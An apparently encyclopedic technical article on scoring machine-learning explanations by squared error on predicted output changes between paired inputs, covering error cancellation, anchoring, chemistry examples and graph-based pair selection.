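# Squared error on predicted output differences between paired inputs

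## Two ways to score an explanation that makes predictions

Squared error on predicted output differences is a score for explanations of machine-learning models. To compute it, a tester uses the explanation to predict the change in a model's output between two related inputs, subtracts the actual change and squares the result. A more familiar test uses one input at a time and squares the difference between the predicted and actual output. Both tests come from research on simulatability, which is how well a person, or a program standing in for one, can predict what a model will do. The same explanation can score very differently on the two tests.

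### From explanation to predictor

Let f be the model, which takes an input x, such as a review or a loan application, and returns a number f(x). Classifiers also fit this description because they compute a probability or raw score for each class before producing a label.

Let g be the explanation used as a predictor, so that g(x) is the output a user of the explanation would expect at x. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) justify this use in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. If a description captures how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it, and an attempt to do so can fail.

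Some explanations take more work than others to turn into g. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small linear model to f's outputs on perturbed copies of one input. This model is already a function, so anyone can evaluate it at a new point.

A rule in words needs a reader to apply it. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, automates this step by having one language-model agent write explanations in plain language and another make predictions from them. Li's agents predict real outcomes such as customer churn, not a second model's outputs, but they get from words to a prediction in the same way. Inevitably, g depends partly on the reader's skill. For that reason, when Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had language models explain their own answers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they gave the explanations to five different predictor models and averaged the results.

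An explanation in words can also leave a reader unable to predict the output. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) reserves a special value for inputs where this happens. Squared error cannot be computed from such a value, so a tester must either drop those inputs and report how many there were, or require a guess. Hase and Bansal (2020) required a guess in *Evaluating Explainable AI* because dropping inputs would have favoured explanations that cover very few cases.

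Lists of feature weights take the most work to turn into predictions. SHAP, another popular method, returns each feature's contribution to the output for each input it explains. Selbæk and Hammer observe that such a list describes a single input and gives no way to compute anything for other inputs. They therefore collect the lists for many inputs, plot each feature's contribution against the feature's value, and average within bins to get a curve for each feature. To predict the output for a new input, they read the height of each curve at that input's feature value and add the heights.

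### Errors on outputs, errors on changes

The output error at x is e(x) = g(x) − f(x), the prediction minus the actual output, so a negative value means the prediction was too low.

A matched pair is two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that differ only by one deliberate edit. The output change is Δf = f(x₂) − f(x₁), and the predicted change Δg is the explanation's prediction of Δf. When g predicts both outputs, Δg = g(x₂) − g(x₁). The change error is Δg − Δf.

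Suppose a model rates film reviews from 0 to 100 for how favourable they are. It gives one review 70. Someone replaces a phrase of praise with a mild complaint and changes nothing else, and the model gives the edited version 62. A reader who applies the explanation predicts 50 for the original and 43 for the edited version.

| | Original review | Edited review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 70 | 62 | −8 |
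| Prediction from the explanation | 50 | 43 | −7 |
| Error | −20 | −19 | +1 |
| Squared error | 400 | 361 | 1 |

The explanation predicts the model's outputs poorly, missing by about twenty points both times. It still predicts the effect of the edit almost correctly, because the two errors are almost equal and mostly cancel in the subtraction.

The single-output score is the mean squared output error, here (400 + 361)/2 = 380.5. The change score, C, is the mean squared change error over a stated set of pairs. Here the set contains one pair, and C = 1. Lower is better for both scores. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from offsetting each other and gives large errors more weight, so one error of 10 adds as much to the total as a hundred errors of 1.

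A cruder explanation, "reviews of this film score about 66", predicts 66 for both versions. Its output errors are −4 and +4, which give a single-output score of 16, far better than the other explanation's 380.5. But it predicts no change where the model's output fell by 8, so its change score is 64, and the two scores rank the explanations in opposite orders.

A tester with many pairs needs some basic statistics. The mean of a set of numbers is their sum divided by how many there are. The variance measures their spread and is the average of their squared distances from the mean. The covariance of two quantities recorded on the same cases, such as the output errors on the original and edited reviews, is the average product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and low together. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of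 the square roots of the two variances, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1 whatever the units. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation across pairs between the output errors on the first and second inputs.

### Explanations that predict only changes

In the review example, the explanation predicts two outputs, and subtracting one from the other gives the predicted change. Many explanations don't predict the outputs themselves. For example, "Swapping praise for a complaint lowers the output by about seven points" gets the same change score of 1 on this pair. But it can't be scored on single outputs without a starting value, because it doesn't specify whether the original review should get 50, 70 or 90.

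An accumulated local effects plot predicts changes in a model's output rather than the output itself. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, builds the plot by measuring how much the output changes when one feature changes slightly, averaging those changes over data points with similar values of that feature, and adding up the averages along the feature's range. The difference between two heights on the curve is the predicted change. The heights themselves depend on a vertical shift, which Apley sets by convention so that the curve averages zero. Apley compares the method to paired differences in statistics, where subtraction removes the effects of nuisance factors.

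Feature weights also usually describe an output difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that split an output into contributions from features, and finds that all of them require a reference point x′, explicitly or implicitly. Most of these methods divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features. In the present notation, this is an output change with the reference as x₁ and the explained input as x₂, though the two are seldom a matched pair because they may differ in every feature. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the reference output is typically the model's average output or its output on a baseline input, such as an empty string for a text classifier.

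With a base value of 50, contributions of +15, −3 and +8 add up to an output of 70. Without the base value, they show only that the review's output is 20 points above an unspecified baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gives the equation that SHAP satisfies, in which f(x) equals the base value φ₀ plus the sum of the contributions. This equality holds exactly at the explained input, so a single-output score computed there would be perfect by construction and would not test the explanation.

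Testers have supplied the missing level in several ways, and the choice can matter more than the weights. Selbæk and Hammer fit only one quantity, a constant added to their summed curves so that the average prediction equals the average output on the training data. They also warn against a shortcut for SHAP that averages the contribution totals of nearby inputs and adds the base value back. Because each total equals the model's output minus the base value, this just averages the model's outputs at those inputs. Replacing the contributions with invented numbers that have the same totals would not change the predictions, so a good single-output score would not depend on what the explanation attributes to each feature.

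Leaving out the constant also sets a level, because it assumes that the output is zero when every feature is zero. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) does this when it measures faithfulness for numerical outputs as the mean squared gap between f(x) and the weighted sum of the features, with no intercept. For a model with one feature and f(x) = 60 + 2x, a weight of 2 predicts every change perfectly, but at x = 5 it predicts 10 where the model gives 70. A weight of 14 gives exactly 70 at x = 5, but it predicts a rise of 14 from x = 5 to x = 6, where the true rise is 2. Minimising this kind of error near x = 5 therefore pushes the weight towards the misleading value of 14.

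An intercept removes that problem, but it can also account for nearly all of the prediction. Hase and Bansal showed their participants LIME's intercept along with its five feature weights. For one film review that their model classed as positive, the intercept was 0.91 and every weight was smaller than 0.04 in absolute value. In the edited version, three of the five weighted words changed and the model's classification flipped to negative. Removing all three words would have changed the explanation's prediction by less than 0.12, so the explanation agreed with the model's classification of the original but gave almost no indication that the edit would flip it.

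A tester who already knows the model's output on the first input can also use that as the level, adding the predicted change to get an anchored prediction for the second input. In the review example, this gives 70 − 7 = 63, one point from the actual 62, whereas the explanation alone would have predicted 43.

A list of weights doesn't show whether it should count as predicting outputs or changes in outputs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that an explanation's form does not determine what it claims. People can read the same weights as a forecast of how the model's score responds to perturbations, as a ranking of features by importance, or as a selection of a few features, and the right reading depends on how the explanation is used. Infidelity, a squared-change score for feature attributions, is based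 on the forecast reading.

### The question behind each score

The single-output score suits cases where someone needs to know what the model will output for a given input. Suppose a website features only reviews that the model rates 60 or higher. Both versions of the example review qualify, but the explanation wrongly implies that neither does. An editor who wonders whether the change in wording will lower the rating by more than five points needs to know the effect of the edit, and the explanation gives the right answer. Nofshin and colleagues describe a higher-stakes case in which a model has rejected an applicant's loan request and the applicant must decide what to change before applying again.

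Studies with human readers have long separated these questions into forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In Hase and Bansal's version of forward simulation, participants studied sixteen examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its output on new inputs before and after seeing explanations of the examples. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, the model's output on it, and an edited version of the input. They then predicted the output on the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Because the second task gives participants the original output, they can start from it and need only predict how the edit changes it.

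An explanation method that compares inputs with typical examples, which Hase and Bansal call Prototype, raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 percentage points. In forward simulation, accuracy fell by an estimated 2.6 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. This is weak evidence that an explanation can help people predict the effects of edits without helping them predict outputs, because the study had only 32 participants and wide margins of error. The forward task also required people to remember the explained examples, which some found hard.

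Later work that uses language models as the readers keeps the anchored design. Mayne and colleagues gave each predictor model the original question, the original answer and a related question that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. Explanations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points across 18 models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) follows the same two steps for question answering, where the edit replaces the question and keeps the background text. The answers in Mayne and colleagues' study are binary, however, so once a reader knows the original answer, predicting whether it flips is the same task as predicting the new answer. A prediction can get the change right and the level wrong, by twenty points for example, only when the outputs are numerical.

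Nofshin and colleagues define the two tasks with formulas. In forward simulation, the correct answer is f(x). In counterfactual simulation, it is whether f(x + Δ) is at least as large as f(x), where Δ is the edit, so only the direction of the change counts. For the edited review, predicted changes of −1, −7 and −50 would all count as correct, although their squared change errors are 49, 1 and 1,764. Even with only direction scored, people did better on the two tasks with different explanations. Faithful weights, in the sense of the squared gap described above, helped with forward simulation, while robust weights, which vary little between neighbouring inputs, were better for counterfactual simulation. A possible reason can be seen in one of their test functions, which follows a long straight trend with short ripples on top. Weights that track the ripples reproduce nearby outputs closely but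 can point the wrong way for an edit large enough to step over a ripple.

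## How shared error cancels within a pair

In the review example, the explanation missed both of the model's outputs by about twenty points but missed the change between them by only one. When one predictor g supplies both predictions, the change error is simply the difference between the two output errors. Writing e₁ for e(x₁) and e₂ for e(x₂):

Δg − Δf = [g(x₂) − g(x₁)] − [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] = [g(x₂) − f(x₂)] − [g(x₁) − f(x₁)] = e₂ − e₁

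Squaring gives:

(Δg − Δf)² = e₁² + e₂² − 2e₁e₂

The first two terms are the squared output errors, and the third subtracts twice their product. With errors of −20 and −19, the total is 400 + 361 − 760 = 1. The product is positive only when both predictions miss in the same direction. The cruder explanation, which predicted 66 for both versions, missed by −4 and +4, so the product of its errors is −16. The third term then adds 32 to the 32 from the squared errors, and the total is 64.

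An explanation that predicts only changes has a change error but no e₁ or e₂, so we cannot tell how much error cancelled within the pair.

### Averaging over many pairs

To score many pairs, a tester averages this expression. The mean of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean, and the mean of a product equals the covariance plus the product of the two means. Let b₁ and b₂ be the mean output errors on the first and second inputs, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of those errors, meaning the square roots of their variances. Then:

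C = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ + (b₁ − b₂)²

The terms σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much the output errors vary from pair to pair. The term 2ρσ₁σ₂ is twice the covariance of the two errors, and it lowers C when the errors in a pair tend to deviate from their means in the same direction. The last term is the square of the mean change error. It is zero if the average error is the same before and after the edit, however large that error is, and it grows if the explanation consistently overstates or understates the effect of the edit.

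Suppose the tester adds three more reviews, each with an edited version, and finds these errors:

| Pair | Error on original (e₁) | Error on edited version (e₂) | Change error | Squared change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −19 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | −14 | −15 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −26 | −24 | +2 | 4 |
| 4 | −20 | −18 | +2 | 4 |

The mean errors are −20 and −19, the variances are 18 and 10.5, and the covariance is 13.5. The formula gives C = 18 + 10.5 − 27 + 1 = 2.5, which matches the average of the last column. The single-output score is 394.75, and nearly all of it comes from the squared mean errors, 400 and 361. The mean errors add only 1 to C, the square of their difference.

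The same covariance term appears wherever people subtract paired measurements. *The Ancova model for comparing two groups*, a statistics tutorial, uses it for the variance of gain scores, which are measurements after a treatment minus those before it. It also matters when researchers compare two language models on the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the resulting gain in precision "free", because scores are likely to be positively correlated even for unrelated models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the variance of the difference could fall to zero with perfect correlation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that negative correlation could increase it.

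### Why a low change score puts no limit on output error

The two squared output errors can also be split into a part that depends on their sum and a part that depends on their difference:

e₁² + e₂² = ½(e₁ + e₂)² + ½(e₁ − e₂)²

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the two e₁e₂ terms have opposite signs and cancel. For the review, the left-hand side is 761, and the right-hand side is 760.5 + 0.5.

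The change score C depends only on the second part, e₁ − e₂. Adding 30 points to both predictions in a pair raises e₁ + e₂ by 60 but leaves e₁ − e₂ and C unchanged. The same is true for any other amount, even if the amount differs between pairs. A change score of zero is therefore compatible with output errors of any size, unless the scale limits them. If the model's outputs and the predictions must both lie between 0 and 100, no error can exceed 100, whatever the change score is.

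Electrical engineers split a pair of voltages in much the same way, into their average and their difference. A differential amplifier amplifies the difference and suppresses the voltage common to both wires, such as interference. This is useful when the signal is in the difference, but it makes the amplifier poor at measuring the common voltage.

In the other direction there is a limit. Let m be the average of the two errors in a pair, (e₁ + e₂)/2. Halving both sides of the identity and averaging over pairs gives:

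single-output score = mean of m² + C/4

Because m² is never negative, C can be at most four times the single-output score on the same inputs. An explanation that predicts every output perfectly therefore also predicts every change perfectly. The cruder explanation's two errors are equal and opposite, so m is zero and its change score of 64 is exactly four times its single-output score of 16.

This limit may be too loose to be useful. An explanation with a single-output score of 1 could have a change score of up to 4. If each edit moves the output by two points, predicting no change would also score 4, so an explanation can predict outputs to within a point and still be useless for predicting the effects of small edits. This is why change skill compares C with the size of the actual changes.

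### Shared and private error

Suppose the output errors on a pair are e₁ = s + u₁ and e₂ = s + u₂, where s is the error shared by both inputs and u₁ and u₂ are the private errors of each input. The shared error can differ from pair to pair. For example, an explanation's predictions might be 20 points too low for both versions of one review and 30 points too high for both versions of another, so adding one constant to all the predictions would not correct them.

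In the change error, s drops out and leaves u₂ − u₁. Assume that the private errors average zero, have the same variance Var(u), and are uncorrelated with each other and with s. Then:

C = 2Var(u)

The factor of 2 arises because each prediction brings its own private error. The output errors have variance σ² = Var(s) + Var(u), and their covariance within a pair is Var(s), so ρ = Var(s)/σ². In this model the error correlation is the fraction of the error variance that the two inputs share. The change score can therefore also be written as:

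C = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The general formula for C gives the same result whenever the two variances are equal and there is no mean error. This derivation also covers negative correlations, which the shared-plus-private model cannot produce.

With σ = 10 and no mean error, the single-output score is 100. If ρ = 0.95, C is 10. If ρ = 0, nothing cancels on average, and C is 200, the sum of the two predictions' mean squared errors. If ρ = −0.5, the errors tend to have opposite signs, and C rises to 300.

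Any positive correlation brings C below 2σ², the sum of the two mean squared output errors. C falls below σ², the mean squared error of one prediction, only when ρ exceeds ½. At ρ = 0.3, for example, C is 140, because less error cancels than the second prediction adds. *Catalyst Property Prediction with CatBERTa* (2023) warns that a predicted difference will be less accurate than the individual predictions if their errors are independent or have negative covariance. By the formula above, this is also true for positive correlations below ½. A mean error common to both inputs lowers this threshold because it raises the mean squared error of one prediction without changing C.

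Measurements from chemistry fall on both sides of the threshold. An adsorption energy is the energy change when a molecule attaches to a surface, and chemists searching for catalysts mostly want to compare such energies. They can compute them with density functional theory (DFT), a computationally intensive quantum-mechanical method, or estimate them faster with neural networks trained on DFT results. *Beyond Independent Error Assumptions in Large GNN Atomistic Models* (Ock, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on about 31,000 arrangements of molecules on surfaces, which form some 483 million pairs. Here, DFT is f and the network is g. The results for GemNet-OC-Large, one of the most accurate networks, were as follows.

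| What the network predicts | Standard deviation of the error (eV) | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A single adsorption energy | 0.68 | |
| The difference within a pair, all pairs | 0.97 | 0 |
| Pairs with only the molecule or only the surface in common | 0.86 and 0.92 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Pairs with the same molecule and surface but different positions | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| The same, where both energies are within 0.5 eV of the lowest | 0.28 | 0.9 |

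The last column comes from solving C = 2σ²(1 − ρ) for ρ, with σ = 0.68 in every row. This is rough because arrangements close to the lowest energy may be easier to predict individually, which would make the last correlation too high. Over all pairs, the error on a difference is about √2 times the error on a single energy, as it would be if the errors were independent. Sharing a molecule or a surface reduces the error only slightly. Only the nearly identical arrangements clear the threshold. Their error of 0.28 eV is well below 0.68 eV, but it is still twice the average actual difference among them, which is 0.14 eV.

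More accurate single predictions did not increase cancellation. The error on single energies fell from 0.97 eV with DimeNet++ to 0.68 eV with the later GemNet-OC. Errors on differences also fell, but comparing similar arrangements reduced the error, relative to the error over all pairs, by about the same proportion as before or less. Ock and colleagues conclude that error cancellation deserves attention as a separate target.

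### What makes an error shared

The simplest shared error is a wrong base value. If an explanation has the right weights but a base value 20 points too low, it underpredicts both outputs by 20 points but predicts the difference between them exactly.

Wong, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Range Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Defect Energetics in SrTiO3*, found errors of this kind in all four machine-learning models they trained to predict the energy of a crystal. Each model's energies differ from DFT by a constant offset. When two structures contain the same atoms in the same proportions, the offset is the same for both and cancels exactly in the difference between their energies. It does not cancel between structures of different composition, because nothing in the training makes their offsets match. The researchers therefore ruled out using the models to compare the stability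 of two defects that remove different atoms.

A feature that the explanation omits can also produce a shared error, provided the edit leaves that feature alone. Suppose the review model computes 30 + 4p, where p is the number of phrases of praise, and adds 20 points if the review is long. An explanation that mentions only praise predicts 30 + 4p. For a long review, its predictions are 20 points too low both before and after someone removes a phrase of praise, so the errors cancel and it correctly predicts a fall of 4 points. Statisticians use this cancellation deliberately. *Pairwise Difference Estimation of High Dimensional Partially Linear Model* (2017) treats the outcome as the sum of a linear part and a part of unknown shape. If the unknown part is equal for two observations, subtracting one from the other removes it, and the linear part can be estimated without modelling the rest.

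The error from omitting a feature does not fully cancel when that feature interacts with the edited one, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose each phrase of praise adds only 2 points in a long review, so the model computes 50 + 2p, where p is the number of phrases. For a long review with five phrases of praise, the model gives 60 and the explanation predicts 50. With four phrases, the model gives 58 and the explanation predicts 46. The errors are −10 and −12, and the change error is −2. The edit does not change the review's length, but because the explanation omits length, it also gets the effect of praise wrong. In general, only the part of an omitted feature's contribution that does not depend on the edited feature cancels.

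Whether a shared error cancels also depends on the scale of the output. Many classifiers compute a raw score and convert it to a probability with an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose an edit lowers a model's raw score from 3 to 2, and an explanation predicts a fall from 1 to 0. The explanation is 2 too low both times, so its change error is zero. After conversion, the model's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.88, while the predicted ones are 0.73 and 0.50. The model's probability falls by 0.07, but the explanation predicts a fall of 0.23. The change error is now about −0.16, because the model's scores are on the flat part of the curve and the predicted scores are on the steep part. The same explanation can therefore get a perfect change score on raw scores and a poor one on probabilities, so a tester needs to report which scale was used.

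Large edits also leave the two inputs with less in common. *An algorithm for atom-centered lossy compression of the atomic orbital basis* (2025) tests a way to reduce the computation needed for DFT, which introduces small errors in the computed energies. The errors in single energies were similar across two standard sets of chemical problems. As the strength of the compression varied, the errors in energy differences were stable on one set but fluctuated wildly on the other. One reason is that errors cancel less when the atoms on the two sides of a reaction are bonded very differently.

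### When errors cancel only in part

Two errors can rise and fall together perfectly and still fail to cancel. Suppose e₂ = k·e₁ for some number k. The squared change error is then:

C = (1 − k)²e₁²

Over many pairs with the same positive k, the errors have a correlation of 1, but they cancel completely only if k is 1. In the review example, k = 0.95, so the squared change error is 0.05² × 400 = 1. With the same first error and k = 0.5, it would be 100. At k = 0 or k = 2 it would be 400, equal to the squared error on the first input, and at k = −1 it would be 1,600.

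Errors proportional to the output follow this rule. An explanation that always predicts 90% of the model's output predicts 63 and 55.8 when the model gives 70 and 62. Its output errors are −7 and −6.2, and its change error is 0.8, a tenth of the actual change. The explanation is off by 10% on both outputs and changes, so its error on changes is smaller only because changes are usually smaller than outputs.

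In the formula for many pairs, the corresponding problem arises when σ₁ and σ₂ differ. If the errors on the edited inputs hardly vary, σ₂ is close to zero, and so is the cancelling term 2ρσ₁σ₂, whatever the correlation. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) shows this with image classifiers that label the original and an altered version of the same image. It measures whether each label is correct rather than an output error, but the arithmetic is the same. Under digital corruptions, the variance of the difference was about a third of the sum of the two separate variances, which corresponds to ρ of about two-thirds if those variances are equal. On one collection of real images, this ratio was 0.87. It approached 1 on the most extreme recaptured images, where correctness on the altered versions had almost no variance.

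The two errors can also have unequal weights in the subtraction. To find the energy of a chemical reaction, chemists multiply each substance's energy by its number of molecules before subtracting. In the study of compressed DFT calculations, some reactions involved methane, which had no error to offset the others, and several molecules of ethane, whose error was multiplied. The error in the reaction energy was then larger than the errors in the total energies.

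### Using one known output

An explanation with a large shared error can still predict outputs well if someone supplies the model's output on the first input. The anchored prediction for the second input is f(x₁) + Δg. Its error is:

f(x₁) + Δg − f(x₂) = Δg − Δf

The anchored prediction's error equals the change error, so their squares are also equal. In the review example, the anchored prediction of 63 has a squared error of 1, compared with 361 without the anchor. When one output in a pair is known, a good predictor of changes can therefore predict the other output well. The anchor helps with other inputs only to the extent that they have the same shared error.

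Anchoring can also increase the error. The cruder explanation predicts no change, so its anchored prediction for the edited review is 70, which is 8 points off, while its unanchored prediction of 66 was 4 points off. If the two errors have mean zero and equal variance σ², anchoring changes the mean squared error on the second input from σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller when ρ exceeds ½ and larger when ρ is below ½.

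The anchored prediction equals g(x₂) − e₁, so it subtracts the explanation's whole error on the first input from its prediction for the second. When the correlation is intermediate, a tester who has estimated ρ from other pairs can subtract ρe₁ instead, which gives a mean squared error of σ²(1 − ρ²). With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this partial correction has a mean squared error of 75, compared with 100 for both the explanation alone and the fully anchored prediction.

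Analysts of clinical trials have the same choice when patients are measured before and after treatment. They can use the final measurement alone, subtract the initial one, or adjust for the initial one by regression. *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* (Senn, König and Posch, 2026) shows that in large samples the regression adjustment gives a variance no higher than that of either alternative, whatever the correlation. In small samples, estimating the correlation adds error, so the simpler methods could do better when the correlation is very low or very high.

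Twin neural network regression relies entirely on anchors. It trains a network F to predict the difference between the outputs of two inputs, then predicts a single output by adding that difference to an anchor's known output, y₂ = F(x₂, x₁) + y₁ (*Inverting Non-Injective Functions with Twin Neural Network Regression*, 2026). Wetzel (2023), in *How to get the most out of Twinned Regression Methods*, averages the results from several anchors. The shared-plus-private model suggests why this helps. If n anchors and the new input all have the same shared error, averaging reduces the mean squared error from 2Var(u) to (1 + 1/n)Var(u), because the anchors' private errors average out and only the new input's private error remains in full.

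Tests like the one in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* include an anchor whether or not the explanation is given, so the explanation's measured benefit excludes what the anchor alone provides. For numerical outputs, using the anchor alone amounts to the no-change baseline. In the review example, this baseline predicts 70 for the edited version, with a squared error of 64. Adding the explanation reduces the squared error to 1.

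Even a question about change can depend on the level of the original output. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) has a language model predict whether an edit will make a model's output higher, lower or similar, where "similar" means a change of less than 5% of the original output. A fall of 3 points therefore counts as similar if the original output is 70, but as lower if it is 50. In the review example, a reader who takes the level of 50 from the explanation could predict the size of the change perfectly and still choose the wrong answer.

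An anchor must correct both predictions. Suppose a tester replaces the explanation's prediction for the original review with the known output of 70 but keeps its prediction of 43 for the edited version. The implied change is then −27, while the actual change is −8. The squared change error rises from 1 to 361 because the error on the original no longer cancels the error on the edited version.

Shared errors can stop cancelling when chemists recompute only some of a network's predictions with DFT. In *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied a method that selects the arrangements of a molecule's atoms with the largest expected errors and replaces their predicted energies with DFT results. In four of their eight combinations of dataset and network, the correlation between the errors on two arrangements of the same molecule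 fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.55–0.60 after the replacement. Across all eight combinations, replacing more predictions made the energy differences less accurate at some stage for between 45% and 95% of molecules.

The replacements still reduced the average error on energy differences by at least 36% in every combination, but on one of the three datasets they made the networks worse at identifying a molecule's lowest-energy arrangement. Ryu and colleagues consider this consistent with lost cancellation, though they did not establish the cause of each failure. On another dataset, the correlation was near zero before the replacements and rose after them. A few of the original predictions had been very inaccurate, and these large errors, specific to individual arrangements, had outweighed any error the arrangements shared.

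## Which pairs are scored decides which errors go unseen

A tester who scores changes must choose which pairs to include. This choice can move the change score from perfect to the worst possible value, even when the explanation and the inputs stay the same.

Suppose an explanation's output errors on four inputs are 10, 10, −10 and −10, so the single-output score is 100. If the tester pairs input 1 with 2 and input 3 with 4, the errors within each pair are equal and cancel. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 instead makes every change error −20.

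| Pairs scored | Sum of squared change errors | Number of pairs | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 800 | 2 | 400 |
| All distinct pairs | 1,600 | 6 | 266.7 |
| All ordered pairs, including each input with itself | 3,200 | 16 | 200 |

### Pairs drawn at random

Suppose the tester draws both inputs of every pair independently from the same collection. The squared change error is e₁² + e₂² − 2e₁e₂, as for any pair. The first two terms both average to the mean squared error. Because the draws are independent, the mean of e₁e₂ is the product of the two means, which is the squared mean error. Therefore:

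C = 2(mean of e² − (mean of e)²) = 2Var(e)

Adding the same constant to all the predictions leaves the variance and C unchanged, and this is the only kind of error that doesn't affect them. If the explanation's errors were all equal, adding 30 points to its predictions for half of the inputs would raise the variance to 225 and C to 450. The scale-invariant error used for depth maps relies on the same identity.

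The four pairs of reviews tabulated earlier had a single-output score of 394.75 and a C of 2.5 over matched pairs. Their mean error is −19.5, whose square is 380.25, so C over pairs drawn at random from all eight reviews is 2(394.75 − 380.25) = 29. The random-pair C includes differences in error between reviews, such as errors near −14 on one and near −25 on another, that the matched-pair C leaves out.

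Independent draws sometimes pick the same input twice. In the four-input example, four of the sixteen ordered pairs are self-pairs of this kind. Their change errors are always zero, so they increase the number of pairs without adding to the sum, which lowers C from 266.7 to 200. In general, leaving out self-pairs multiplies C by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. This factor is 4/3 for four inputs and about 1.001 for a thousand. Without self-pairs, C is still twice a variance, but the variance is computed by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians usually do when they estimate a variance from a sample.

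### Pairs as links in a graph

Most test sets fall between separate matched pairs and all possible pairs. A tester might compare one review with five edited versions of it, or some of the edited versions with each other. The tester can find which errors such a set misses by drawing a point for each input and a link for each scored pair.

The graph Laplacian, L, is a table of numbers that records the links. Each diagonal entry is the number of links at that input. The entry in row i and column j is −1 if inputs i and j share a link and 0 if they do not. For the matched pairs 1–2 and 3–4, the Laplacian is:

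| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Let e be the list of output errors. The expression eᵀLe means multiplying each entry of L by the errors for its row and its column, then adding all the results. This gives the sum of the squared change errors:

eᵀLe = sum over scored pairs of (eᵢ − eⱼ)²

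This follows from expanding each square on the right. Every link contributes eᵢ² and eⱼ², so each input's squared error appears once for each link that includes it, matching the diagonal entries. The remaining term, −2eᵢeⱼ, comes from the two entries of −1, one on each side of the diagonal. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs gives C.

von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, proves a more general version in which links can have different weights, so a tester could count some pairs more heavily than others. She also notes that linking a point to itself leaves L unchanged. Self-pairs therefore affect C only through the number of pairs in the denominator.

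A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so C is zero only if the errors at the two ends of every link are equal. The error must then be the same throughout each connected group, meaning a set of inputs that can be reached from one another along links, but it can differ between groups. Adding a separate constant to the predictions in each group never changes C, even when C is not zero.

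A hundred matched pairs with no inputs in common form a hundred groups, so the score hides a hundred constants. A review and its five edited versions form one group if the tester compares each version with the original. Comparing the versions with one another as well would still leave one hidden constant. When there are too many links to follow by eye, the tester can find the number of groups by counting the zero eigenvalues of L. An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which Lv = λv for some list v that is not all zeros.

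### Joining the groups

One extra pair can join two groups. In the four-input example, adding the pair 2–3, which has a squared change error of 400, raises C from 0 to 133.3. All four inputs are then in one group, and only a constant error shared by all of them stays hidden. Joining a hundred separate matched pairs into one group takes at least 99 linking pairs. If the tester only wants to estimate how large the hidden differences are, a random sample of pairs from the whole collection is enough, because C on that sample estimates 2Var(e).

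Linking pairs and matched pairs measure different things. The two reviews in a linking pair are unrelated and differ in many ways, so the error on that pair is a poor measure of how well a model predicts the effect of a single edit. Averaging the two kinds of pair together can also hide a large error on a linking pair. If a hundred matched pairs have no change error and one linking pair has a squared error of 400, the average is about 4. It is better to report the two scores separately.

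Even when the scored pairs join every input into one group, C can be small while output errors differ widely. Suppose the pairs link a hundred inputs in a chain, and the output error rises by 1 at each step. Every squared change error is 1, so C is 1. But the errors at the two ends differ by 99, and the variance of the output errors is about 833.

How far errors can drift apart in this way depends on the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, λ₂, which *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) describes as a measure of how well connected a graph is. For n inputs in one group and P scored pairs:

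Var(e) ≤ P·C/(nλ₂)

This holds because, after the mean error is subtracted, eᵀLe is at least λ₂ times the sum of the squared errors. For the chain of a hundred inputs, λ₂ is about 0.001, and the limit on the variance is about 1,003. For all six pairs among four inputs, λ₂ is 4, and the limit is exactly 100, which is the actual variance. The same average change error therefore limits output errors much more tightly when the tester has compared distant inputs directly.

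### Supplying one output per group

If an explanation predicts how the model's output changes between inputs in a group, and the tester knows the output on one of those inputs, adding the predicted changes to that output gives a prediction for every other input in the group. This requires one known output per group, so a hundred inputs linked into a single group need only one.

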